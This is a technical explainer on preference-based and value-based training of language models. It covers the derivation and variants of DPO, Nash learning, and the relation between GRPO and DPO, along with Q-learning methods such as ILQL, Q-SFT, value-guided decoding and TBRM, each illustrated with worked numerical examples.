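Suppose an agent that fixes software bugs succeeds in 25% of its runs. In one run it finds the cause of a bug, which raises its chance of success to 95%, but later deletes the wrong file and fails. With a baseline of 0.25, every step in the run gets an advantage of −0.25, including the discovery. An accurate critic with λ = 0 would give the discovery +0.70 and the deletion −0.95.

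Over many runs with the same discovery, the group baseline gets this right too. The discovery earns +0.75 in 95% of them and −0.25 in 5%, which averages +0.70. The theorem guarantees this average but does not specify the number of runs needed to get close to it. Long runs on the same bug soon diverge, so few will contain the same discovery.

These methods can handle long answers, since DAPO worked with answers of up to 20,480 tokens. Agents' runs are harder because they also involve tool calls and waiting, which make large groups slow and expensive. A hard task may also produce a group with no successes, which gives the policy no training signal. If an agent succeeds in 5% of its runs, a group of 16 has a 44% chance of containing no successes.

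## How does DPO work without a reward model?

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, using nearly the same loss that trains a reward model. It needs no rollouts or scores, whereas GRPO removes the critic but still needs a score for every rollout. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives the method from the usual RLHF objective, which is to maximize average reward minus a KL penalty.

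The derivation works because that objective has an exact solution, a formula that gives the one best policy for each reward. The formula also works in reverse, so every policy is the best one for some reward. A developer can therefore fit a reward to people's choices by training the policy itself.

### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt, the objective is the average over the policy's responses of

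$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Now define a policy that multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for $r$ and inserting the result into the objective turns the objective into

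$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

In the email example, the polite reply scores 1.5 and the curt one 0.5, and the reference model writes each half the time. At β = 1, the two terms are 0.5 × 4.48 = 2.24 and 0.5 × 1.65 = 0.82. Their sum $Z$ is about 3.07, so the best policy writes the polite reply 73% of the time.

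$Z$ is a sum over every possible response, so it is easy to compute when there are only two. But a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens can write more than $10^{255}$ different responses of 50 tokens. Researchers knew the formula for $\pi^*$ before DPO, but $Z$ made it hard to use.

### From the reward to the loss

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

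The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two rewards in a pair, so $Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, cancels. What remains is β times the difference between two log-ratios. For the policy in training, with $y^+$ as the chosen response and $y^-$ as the rejected one, that difference is

$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

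and the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta h)$$

averaged over all pairs. This is the reward model's loss with βh in place of the difference in scores. Rafailov and colleagues also give a version for full rankings, like those from InstructGPT's labellers, in which $Z$ cancels in the same way.

The implicit reward, β times a response's log-ratio, looks like a restrictive formula for a reward, but it excludes nothing that matters. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every family of rewards that differ only in this way contains exactly one that fits the formula. They also point out that $\beta\log Z(x)$ does the work of a baseline. PPO needs a critic or something similar to estimate such a term and keep its gradients from becoming too noisy, whereas DPO never has to compute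 it. (Later work also interprets the log-ratios token by token, as a value function.)

### One training pair

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the chosen reply about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, a log-ratio of +2. The rejected reply is about a twentieth as likely as before, a log-ratio of −3. Then $h$ is 5 and the margin βh is 0.5. Under the policy's implicit reward, the probability that a labeller would pick the chosen reply is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is 0.47.

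Training moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

The term in brackets makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−βh), here 0.38, is the probability of the wrong choice under the implicit reward. Pairs that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order therefore get the most weight, as in reward-model training.

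| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Predicted preference | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| +20 | −30 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The second and third rows have the same loss, although both responses have become less likely in the third row. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so DPO can lower the probability of chosen responses as long as that of rejected responses falls further.

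The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. When summarizing Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote "when" over and over. They attribute this to the lack of a limit on how far training can lower a response's probability. In DPO, the weight shrinks the update once the margin is large.

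### What the derivation assumes

DPO and PPO-based RLHF have the same optimal policy only under certain conditions. People's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and β must be positive. The reference model must give every response a probability above zero, since no reward can raise a probability of zero. The policy must also be able to represent any distribution over responses, which a real network can only approximate because changing its weights for one response affects others.

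The data must also cover the responses that matter, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the reference model writes a polite reply 45% of the time, a curt one 45% and a bad joke 10%, and the dataset compares only the polite and curt replies. A policy that writes the three responses 86%, 4% and 10% of the time has almost the same DPO loss as one that writes them 20%, 1% and 79% of the time, because both make the polite reply about 20 times as likely as the curt one. The loss does not penalise the second policy for telling more jokes. In PPO, the policy would generate the joke during training, the reward model would score it, and the KL penalty would penalise the increase in its probability.

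Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the preference pairs as the reference model. If that model isn't available, they first fine-tune another model on the chosen responses and use that, so that the reference model is likely to generate text like the data.

### IPO and the problem of certain preferences

Most variants of DPO change one part of its loss. In the table below, $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ are the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and a bar marks a per-token average.

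| Method | Loss | Main change from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ | |
| IPO | $\big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$ | A fixed target for $h$, no Bradley–Terry formula |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\ \delta-\ell^++\ell^-)$, plus a fine-tuning loss | Stops at a fixed gap |
| KTO | $w\,\big[1-\sigma(\pm(\beta g-z))\big]$ | Single responses marked good or bad |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\bar\ell^+-\bar\ell^-)-\gamma\big)$ | No reference model, averages over length |
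| ORPO | $-\bar\ell^+-\lambda\log\sigma(\log o^+-\log o^-)$ | No reference model, includes fine-tuning |

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They identify two approximations in RLHF: that scores for single responses can replace preferences between pairs, and that a reward model trained on old responses remains accurate on the policy's new ones. DPO avoids the second approximation but still makes the first.

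If labellers always prefer a polite reply to a curt one, the Bradley–Terry formula can match their preference only with an infinite difference in rewards. DPO's loss therefore keeps falling as that difference grows, and its minimum is a policy that never writes the curt reply, whatever the value of β. Such data are common, because a pair with only one label looks like a 100% preference. A separate reward model doesn't fit its data perfectly, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes this imperfect fit as a source of regularisation that DPO loses.

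IPO maximises the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent μ, the policy that wrote the data, minus a KL penalty with weight τ. The best policy has the same form as before, with the win rate in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]\Big)$$

Here $P(y\succ y')$ is the probability that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. A win rate can't exceed 1, so even always preferring one reply to another has a limited effect. Suppose μ produces the polite and curt email replies half the time each, and the judge always prefers the polite one. If a reply compared with itself counts as half a win, the polite reply wins 75% of the time and the curt one 25%. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by τ gives the target $1/(2\tau)$ in IPO's loss.

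At τ = 0.1 the target is 5. The pair in the earlier example has $h=5$, so IPO would stop there, while DPO would keep increasing the margin. At $h=8$, IPO would push the two replies back towards each other. (The scale varies between papers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets the target for βh at 1 rather than ½, which doubles the target for $h$ at the same β.)

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that giving every pair the same target strengthens the training signal on close calls and weakens it on clear ones. Collecting several labels per pair would reduce this problem. If half the labellers prefer each reply, the targets are +5 and −5, and IPO settles at 0. With one label, a near tie gets the full target of 5.

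*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a perfect IPO loss doesn't guarantee the right ranking either. If the reference model assigns the rejected response 400 times the probability of the chosen one, a log-difference of about 6, then shifting that difference by 5 in favor of the chosen response still leaves the rejected one more likely.

### Other losses and labels

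Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge loss, which is zero once the log-probability of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by a margin δ. With δ = 1, this happens when the chosen response is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. Beyond that point the hinge loss has no gradient, so unlike IPO, SLiC doesn't shrink the gap if it grows further. An additional fine-tuning loss keeps the policy close to good example texts.

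KTO does not need paired responses. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) traces it to prospect theory, the psychological theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In KTO's loss, $g$ is a response's log-ratio and $z$ is the reference point, an estimate of β times the policy's current KL divergence. The sign is plus for good responses and minus for bad ones, and the weight $w$ can differ between the two.

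If β is 0.1, $z$ is 0.1 and $w$ is 1, a good reply with a log-ratio of +2 has a loss of 1 − σ(0.1) = 0.48, and a bad one with −3 has a loss of 1 − σ(0.4) = 0.40. The two replies may answer different prompts, so a developer can train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The gradient is strongest near the reference point and weak far from it on either side. KTO therefore largely ignores responses that the policy gets badly wrong, whereas DPO gives such examples the most weight. Ignoring them helps if the label is a mistake but hurts if the example is merely hard.

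SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected replies. If the chosen reply averages −1.0 and the rejected one −1.2, the difference is 0.2 regardless of their lengths. With β = 2 and a required margin γ of 0.5, the loss is −log σ(0.4 − 0.5) = 0.74. Averaging over length removes an incentive to write longer replies, and dropping the reference model saves memory. But without that model, the loss no longer measures how far the policy has moved, so a low learning rate and a short run have to limit the change.

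ORPO compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses. If $q$ is the geometric mean probability of a response's tokens, the response's odds are $o=q/(1-q)$. A mean of 0.6 for the chosen response gives odds of 1.5, and a mean of 0.5 for the rejected one gives odds of 1. The preference term is then $-\log \sigma(\log(1.5/1))$, or about 0.51. The term $-\bar\ell^+$ is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, which is why ORPO can start from a base model.

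Some of these differences are smaller than they look. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) rewrites the losses of 33 methods in a common form and finds that SimPO and ORPO are equivalent, meaning that they rank responses the same way. Both compare responses by the average probability of their tokens. ORPO converts this average to odds, which rise whenever the average does. The two methods' gradients can still differ, and so can the models they produce.

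### Online and iterative DPO

A fixed dataset becomes less useful as DPO training goes on. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin have almost no weight in the gradient, and the policy may make new mistakes that none of the pairs contain. Online DPO replaces the dataset with pairs that the current policy generates. Iterative DPO does this in rounds, with a large batch of new pairs in each.

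In one round, the policy might write four replies to the student's question, and a reward model might score them 1.9, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4. A common choice is to use the best and worst as the chosen and rejected replies. The DPO loss then updates the policy, which writes new replies for the next round. The label doesn't record the size of the gap between the scores, so gaps of 1.5 and 0.01 produce the same label.

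This change brings back some of the work that DPO avoids, because training again has to generate text and get it judged. If a reward model does the judging, online DPO uses three networks (policy, reference model and reward model). GRPO with a reward model and a KL penalty also uses three, and PPO uses four. The policy can also exploit the reward model's errors again. Human judges are too slow for online training but can label the pairs between rounds of iterative DPO.

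Rafailov and colleagues also raised the possibility of having the DPO-trained policy label its own new responses with its implicit reward. This would work without an extra network, but it would add no outside judgement.

Developers also have to choose the reference model for each round. If they replace it with the latest policy, the KL penalty no longer limits the total change. With the same reward in each round and perfect training, the exponential factors multiply:

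$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Running $k$ rounds produces the same policy as running one round with β/$k$. In the email example with β = 1, the polite reply's share rises from 50% to 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. If every round used the original reference model, the share would stay at 73%.

### Preferences that no single reward can express

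A group's preferences can be circular even when each labeller's are consistent. Suppose three people rank a short reply (A), a detailed one (B) and an apologetic one (C). The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this situation as having no Condorcet winner, the voting-theory term for a response that would beat every other in a majority vote.

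Gaikwad gives a simple test for cycles. If preferences come from scores, the differences around any loop must add up to zero:

$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0$$

In the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference of two to one corresponds to a score difference of log 2, or 0.69. No scores can produce the three differences here, because they add up to 2.08 instead of zero.

If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three replies the same score. DPO then leaves the policy equal to the reference model, whatever β is. If the reference model writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, a policy that always writes C would beat the DPO policy in 55% of comparisons, because C usually beats A.

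Nash learning from human feedback deals with this by treating training as a game between two policies. Each writes a response, the judge picks one, and each policy tries to maximise its win rate minus a KL penalty. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, at which neither policy can do better by changing. According to Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, it satisfies

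$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]\Big)$$

Without the KL penalty, the equilibrium in the example is to write each reply a third of the time. No other policy can then win more than half of its comparisons against this mixture. The penalty moves the equilibrium towards the reference model.

The formula differs from IPO's only in the opponent, which is now the policy itself. The difference matters when preferences are circular. C has the highest win rate against the fixed reference model, so a policy trained with IPO and a weak penalty would write C almost every time. If the opponent changes along with the policy, the policy can't settle on C, because B beats C in two comparisons out of three. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that the online version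 of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm for Nash learning.

The example suggests that Gaikwad's classification is too coarse. Gaikwad puts Nash-MD in the same class as DPO because both can express a policy's preferences through its log-ratios, but every policy has log-ratios, and these never form a cycle, whatever data the policy was trained on. In the example, DPO would return the reference model's 60–30–10 split, whereas Nash learning would move towards an even split.

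Nash learning also has drawbacks. It needs a judge that compares responses in pairs, and the formula for its solution has the policy on both sides, so training has to approach the solution iteratively. It guarantees only that no rival policy wins more than half the time, and a policy that meets this standard may still give each user their least favourite reply a third of the time.

### Is GRPO with pairs the same as DPO?

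Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO is "secretly" DPO, most visibly when it uses groups of two. The advantages in a mixed pair, with one correct and one wrong answer, are then +1 and −1. Leaving aside the KL penalty and the division by length, the first update on such a pair moves the weights in the direction

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

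The bracket is the same as in DPO's gradient.

The match extends to larger groups if the rewards are all 0 or 1. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves this for GRPO without clipping. If $m$ of the $K$ responses in a group are correct, the gradient is the average of this bracket over all pairs of a correct and a wrong response, multiplied by $\sqrt{m(K-m)}/K$. For a group of 16, this factor is 0.24 with one correct answer and 0.5 with eight. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar form.

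The two methods weight the bracket differently. DPO's weight in the earlier example is 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.038, and it shrinks as the margin grows. GRPO's weight for a mixed pair is always ½, however well the policy already separates the two answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* overlooks this difference when it writes the loss for GRPO with pairs using DPO's logarithm and σ function, neither of which appears in the formula from Wu and colleagues.

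DPO and GRPO can end training with different policies even when the preferences are the same. Suppose a judge prefers the polite one of two email replies 73% of the time. If the reference model wrote each reply equally often, DPO with β = 1 stops when the margin between them reaches 1, where the policy writes the polite reply 73% of the time. GRPO with pairs and no KL penalty gives the polite reply +1 in 73% of the pairs that contain both replies and −1 in the other 27%. The average update therefore always favours the polite reply, and its share rises towards 100%.

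Adding GRPO's usual KL penalty doesn't restore the match. Vojnovic and Yun show that the penalty estimates the right divergence, but when responses come from the current policy, its gradient is that of the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. The best policy therefore doesn't have the exponential form that DPO starts from.

They also find that GRPO with pairs maximises the probability of beating the previous policy's response, which, apart from constants, is the win rate in Nash learning. GRPO with pairs therefore seems closer to Nash learning than to DPO. For rewards of 0 and 1, it is also close to an ordinary policy gradient. Wu and colleagues show that if a policy answers correctly with probability $p$, the average advantage over many pairs is $1-p$ for a correct answer and $-p$ for a wrong one, the same as Dr. GRPO would give in a very large group.

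Larger groups also differ from DPO because a response's advantage depends on the other responses in its group. Gaikwad gives an example with four responses that score 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If only the top two are grouped, their advantages are +1 and −1. In a group with all four, they are about +1.3 and +0.4, so the second response becomes more likely instead of less. In DPO, the effect of a pair doesn't depend on which other responses are present.

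Wu and colleagues' general proof relies on a broad definition of a contrastive loss, which covers any loss whose gradient raises the probability of good responses and lowers that of bad ones, whatever the weights. GRPO and DPO both meet this definition, but so does REINFORCE with a baseline between 0 and 1.

Their experiments support a different conclusion, that GRPO can work with small groups. They trained three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on mathematics, and groups of two reached 98.1% of the average score of groups of 16 with an eighth of the rollouts and about a fifth of the training time. Some losses were larger. One 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 47% of the AIME 2025 problems at least once in 32 attempts after training with groups of two, compared with 56% after training with groups of 16. The runs with groups of two also used eight times the learning rate to compensate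 for fewer updates, so group size wasn't the only difference. None of the runs used DPO, so the experiments don't test whether GRPO and DPO produce similar models.

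## Can a model be aligned by learning values?

Value-based methods, unlike DPO and GRPO, derive a model's probabilities from estimates of future reward. In small tests, some have matched or beaten PPO and GRPO, but few developers use value-based methods as their main training method.

### Q-values for tokens

A Q-value, written $Q(s,a)$, is the expected reward after adding token $a$ to the text $s$ (the prompt and the response so far). PPO's critic makes one prediction for the text so far, which is used only to help update the policy. A value-based method needs a Q-value for every possible next token because it uses these values to choose what to write.

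The Bellman equation links each Q-value to the ones that follow it:

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for the token $a$, usually zero until the last token, and $s'$ is the text with $a$ added. The star means the model makes the best choices from then on. If a token's own reward is zero and the best next token is worth 2, the token is also worth 2. Q-learning, the classic value-based method, adjusts its estimates until the two sides of the equation agree.

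With a KL penalty, the best policy doesn't always pick the token with the highest Q-value, and a softer formula replaces the maximum:

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+V^*(s'),\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_{a}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

$V^*(s)$ is the value of the text itself, and it is zero once the response has ended. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

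DPO's derivation uses the same formula for whole responses. For single tokens, the normalising sum runs over the vocabulary instead of every possible response, so it is feasible to compute. The Q-values are still hard to compute, because they must account for everything that could follow.

Suppose there are only three possible next tokens and β is 1.

| Token | Reference probability | Q-value | Probability × $e^{Q}$ | New probability |
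|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

Token C becomes more than three times as likely but stays behind B, because the reference model rarely writes it.

The fourth column adds up to 2.15, so the value of this text is log 2.15, or 0.77. If no reward arrives earlier, 0.77 is also the Q-value of the token that led to this text. Training can work backwards in this way from the end of a response to its beginning.

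### Q-learning from a fixed dataset

A fixed dataset usually records what happened after only one token at each point, so the network has to estimate the values of the other possible tokens. Taking the maximum in the Bellman equation tends to select estimates that are too high, and further updates spread the error to earlier tokens.

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, designed ILQL to avoid this. It estimates the value of a text only from tokens that occur in the data, using a squared error that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. If two tokens with Q-values of 0 and 1 are equally common, minimising an ordinary squared error gives their average, 0.5. Putting 90% of the weight on underestimates gives 0.9, close to the maximum.

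ILQL uses three networks, all based on GPT-2 small. One imitates the dataset, another predicts Q-values ($Q$) and text values ($V$), and the third is a slowly updated copy of the second, which supplies steadier training targets. An extra loss term pushes down the Q-values of tokens that don't appear in the data. To generate text, ILQL adds a multiple of $Q-V$ to the imitating model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities.

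Learning values is meant to let a model do better than its training data. Snell and colleagues give the example of film comments, where "The movie wasn't" usually begins a negative comment but also begins the most positive ones. A method that learns average outcomes would avoid this opening, while one that uses the Bellman equation can learn that the best continuation makes it worthwhile. In a test, ILQL trained on both toxic and non-toxic online comments produced fewer toxic comments than a model fine-tuned only on the non-toxic ones.

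Later evaluations were less favourable. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, cite two studies in which supervised fine-tuning often beat Q-learning on language tasks. They suspect that Q-learning did worse because its training targets are unstable and because it predicts values with newly initialised layers, which wastes much of what the model learned in pretraining.

Their method, Q-SFT, stores the values in the model's ordinary token probabilities. It assumes that total reward lies between 0 and 1. For each token in the data, the Bellman equation gives a target $w$, and the loss is

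$$-\,w\log p(a\mid s)\;-\;\frac{1-w}{|V|-1}\sum_{a'\neq a}\log p(a'\mid s)$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With $w=1$ this is ordinary fine-tuning. A lower target moves some of the weight to all the other tokens. The learned probability comes out at roughly $w$ times the token's frequency in the data. If a token appears half the time and its target is 0.8, its probability is about 0.4, and dividing by the frequency recovers 0.8 for use in earlier targets.

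Hong and colleagues prove that the learned probability never exceeds the true Q-value, except for tokens whose Q-value is close to zero. Q-SFT needs no new layers, but its targets depend on its own earlier predictions, so it still uses a slowly updated copy of the network.

### Steering a model without retraining it

Value-guided decoding changes a language model's output without changing its weights. A separate value model scores the most likely next tokens, and the program reweights their probabilities with the formula above. In Controlled Decoding (Mudgal et al., 2024), the value model learns to predict the final reward from each partial response.

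These predictions assume that the unsteered model will write the rest of the response. Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *MAVIS*, point out that they undervalue texts with a good but unlikely ending. Suppose the reference model would finish a text with a reward of 1 in 1% of cases and a reward of 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.01. But steering would continue to the end of the response and make the good ending far more likely. At β = 0.1, the correct value is

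$$0.1\times\log(0.99+0.01\,e^{10})\approx 0.54$$

MAVIS therefore trains its value models in rounds. The first round uses responses from the reference model, and later rounds use responses from the steered model. Each goal, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or humour, has a separate value model. Users choose how to weight these value models when the language model generates text, so changing the weights requires no retraining.

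Carleton and colleagues tested MAVIS by using value models based on TinyLlama, a small open model, to steer Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, an AI judge preferred MAVIS to an average of separately fine-tuned models in 67.5% of comparisons at 7 billion parameters and 62% at 13 billion. Against MOODPO, an online DPO method that puts the user's weights in the prompt, MAVIS won 35.5% of comparisons at 7 billion and 62% at 13 billion. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, with each pair of responses judged in both orders.

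MAVIS also matched or exceeded PPO's rewards in most tests, but the test procedure favoured it. Carleton and colleagues kept adding training rounds until MAVIS earned more reward than the competing methods on the test prompts, at a similar or lower KL divergence. They also acknowledge that training MAVIS is more complex than fine-tuning one model per goal and may take longer.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* that steering every token is unnecessary and can do harm. Their method uses the value model only where the language model is uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities. The best entropy threshold was usually around 1.0. At that threshold, the method would not steer the choice with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.90.

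Results were usually best with 20–80% of tokens steered. Steering about 20% worked as well as choosing the best of eight complete responses and used roughly a quarter of the compute. With 20–40% steered, Qwen3 base models matched their officially fine-tuned versions on most tests. Llama 3 base models matched theirs on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty, a shortfall Hu and colleagues attribute to less fluent writing.

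The paper describes the reward model that scored these tests as independent of the one used in training, but both belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and may share errors. A smaller check with GPT-4o as the judge found similar trends.

Hu and colleagues also changed the value model's training loss. When they trained the model to predict the final reward at every token, its predictions became nearly uniform within a response, much like those of the flat critics in PPO. Their new loss requires only the average prediction over a response to match the reward. When every token was steered, Qwen3-1.7B's helpfulness score was 5.5 with the new loss and 3.1 with the old one, compared with 1.8 without steering. But the new loss doesn't ensure that the individual values are right, because predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 fit a reward of 0.5 as well as 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 do.

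### Training on Bellman errors

A value-based method can also train the language model itself, without a separate value network. For the best policy, the Bellman equation and the token formula together give

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

Adding this up over all tokens of a response $y$ cancels every value except the one for the prompt $x$:

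$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=R(x,y)-V^*(x)$$

where $R$ is the total reward. Researchers call this path consistency. It holds for good and bad responses alike, whichever model wrote them, so a policy that violates it has room to improve.

Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM), which Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, trains on the squared violation. Apart from a constant factor, its loss is

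$$\Big(V_\theta(x)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-R(x,y)\Big)^2$$

TBRM treats the model's logits as Q-values and computes $V_\theta(x)$ from the logits for the first token. Suppose β is 0.1 and the prompt's value is 0.4. If a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a log-ratio of 2, the violation is 0.4 + 0.1 × 2 − 1 = −0.4, so training raises both the answer's probability and the prompt's value. If a wrong answer has the same log-ratio and a reward of 0, the violation is +0.6, so training lowers both.

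Yuan and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 math problems. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks, calculated from the score on each.

| Method | Rollouts per prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6% | 44.1% |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3% | 45.4% |

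With one rollout per prompt, TBRM used a third less memory than PPO on the larger model and ran about 1.3 times as fast. It also ran about three times as fast as GRPO with four rollouts. Its accuracy gains are small and not as consistent as Yuan and colleagues claim. On AIME 2024, for example, the larger model scored 25.4% with PPO and 24.1% with TBRM at one rollout each.

TBRM also resembles a policy-gradient method, although it is value-based. Its gradient multiplies every token's $\nabla\log\pi$ by the same violation, so every token in a response gets the same credit, as in GRPO. Its baseline is the prompt's value, which equals DPO's $\beta\log Z(x)$.

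*ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) applies path consistency from every token to the end of the response, so different tokens can get different credit. This requires values that are comparable across positions, which pretrained logits don't provide. Adding 5 to every logit at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the value there by 5. A simple Bellman loss would therefore change the model even if every reward were zero. ShiQ avoids this by subtracting the reference model's values.

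Clavier and colleagues tested ShiQ offline with a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. On helpfulness and harmlessness data, it reached about the same reward as CoPG, an offline method that compares scored pairs, and a higher reward than DPO. ShiQ doesn't need pairs, but it learns from numerical scores, which DPO doesn't use because it learns only which response is better. A reward model scored the responses, so the result doesn't show whether people would prefer ShiQ's answers.

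*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Lianfa Li, 2026), a successor to TBRM, subtracts from each response's violation the average violation of the other responses to the same prompt, as RLOO does with rewards. On Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 74% to 84%. Success on a single attempt barely changed, from 55% to 56%, but reached 64% when the model was also trained on failed solutions as correct solutions for the numbers they had actually produced.

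The subtraction cancels the prompt's value, which is the same for every response. Most of the loss then compares differences in log-ratios with differences in reward, much as DPO does with preferences. The improvement is therefore weak evidence for learning values, and it comes from a single arithmetic game.

### Is a DPO-trained model a Q-function?

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO already learns Q-values. By the token equation above, β times the best policy's log-ratio for a token equals $Q^*-V^*$, the token's advantage if the model continues optimally. These advantages sum to the response's reward minus the prompt's value. The prompt's value cancels within a preference pair, as $Z(x)$ did, leaving DPO's usual loss. DPO can therefore fit a reward that assigns credit to individual tokens, although its original derivation treats the response as a single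 action.

This result concerns what DPO can represent. Rafailov and colleagues also show that any language model's logits are optimal Q-values for some reward. That reward may not be the intended one, so a model's token values can be wrong even though its logits form a Q-function.

The preference data only partly determine those values. DPO's loss depends on the sum of a response's token log-ratios, so a two-token answer with log-ratios of +2 and 0 has the same loss as one with +1 and +1. If the data covered every possible response to a prompt, only one set of token values would fit. Real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt, so the token values also depend on how the network generalises.

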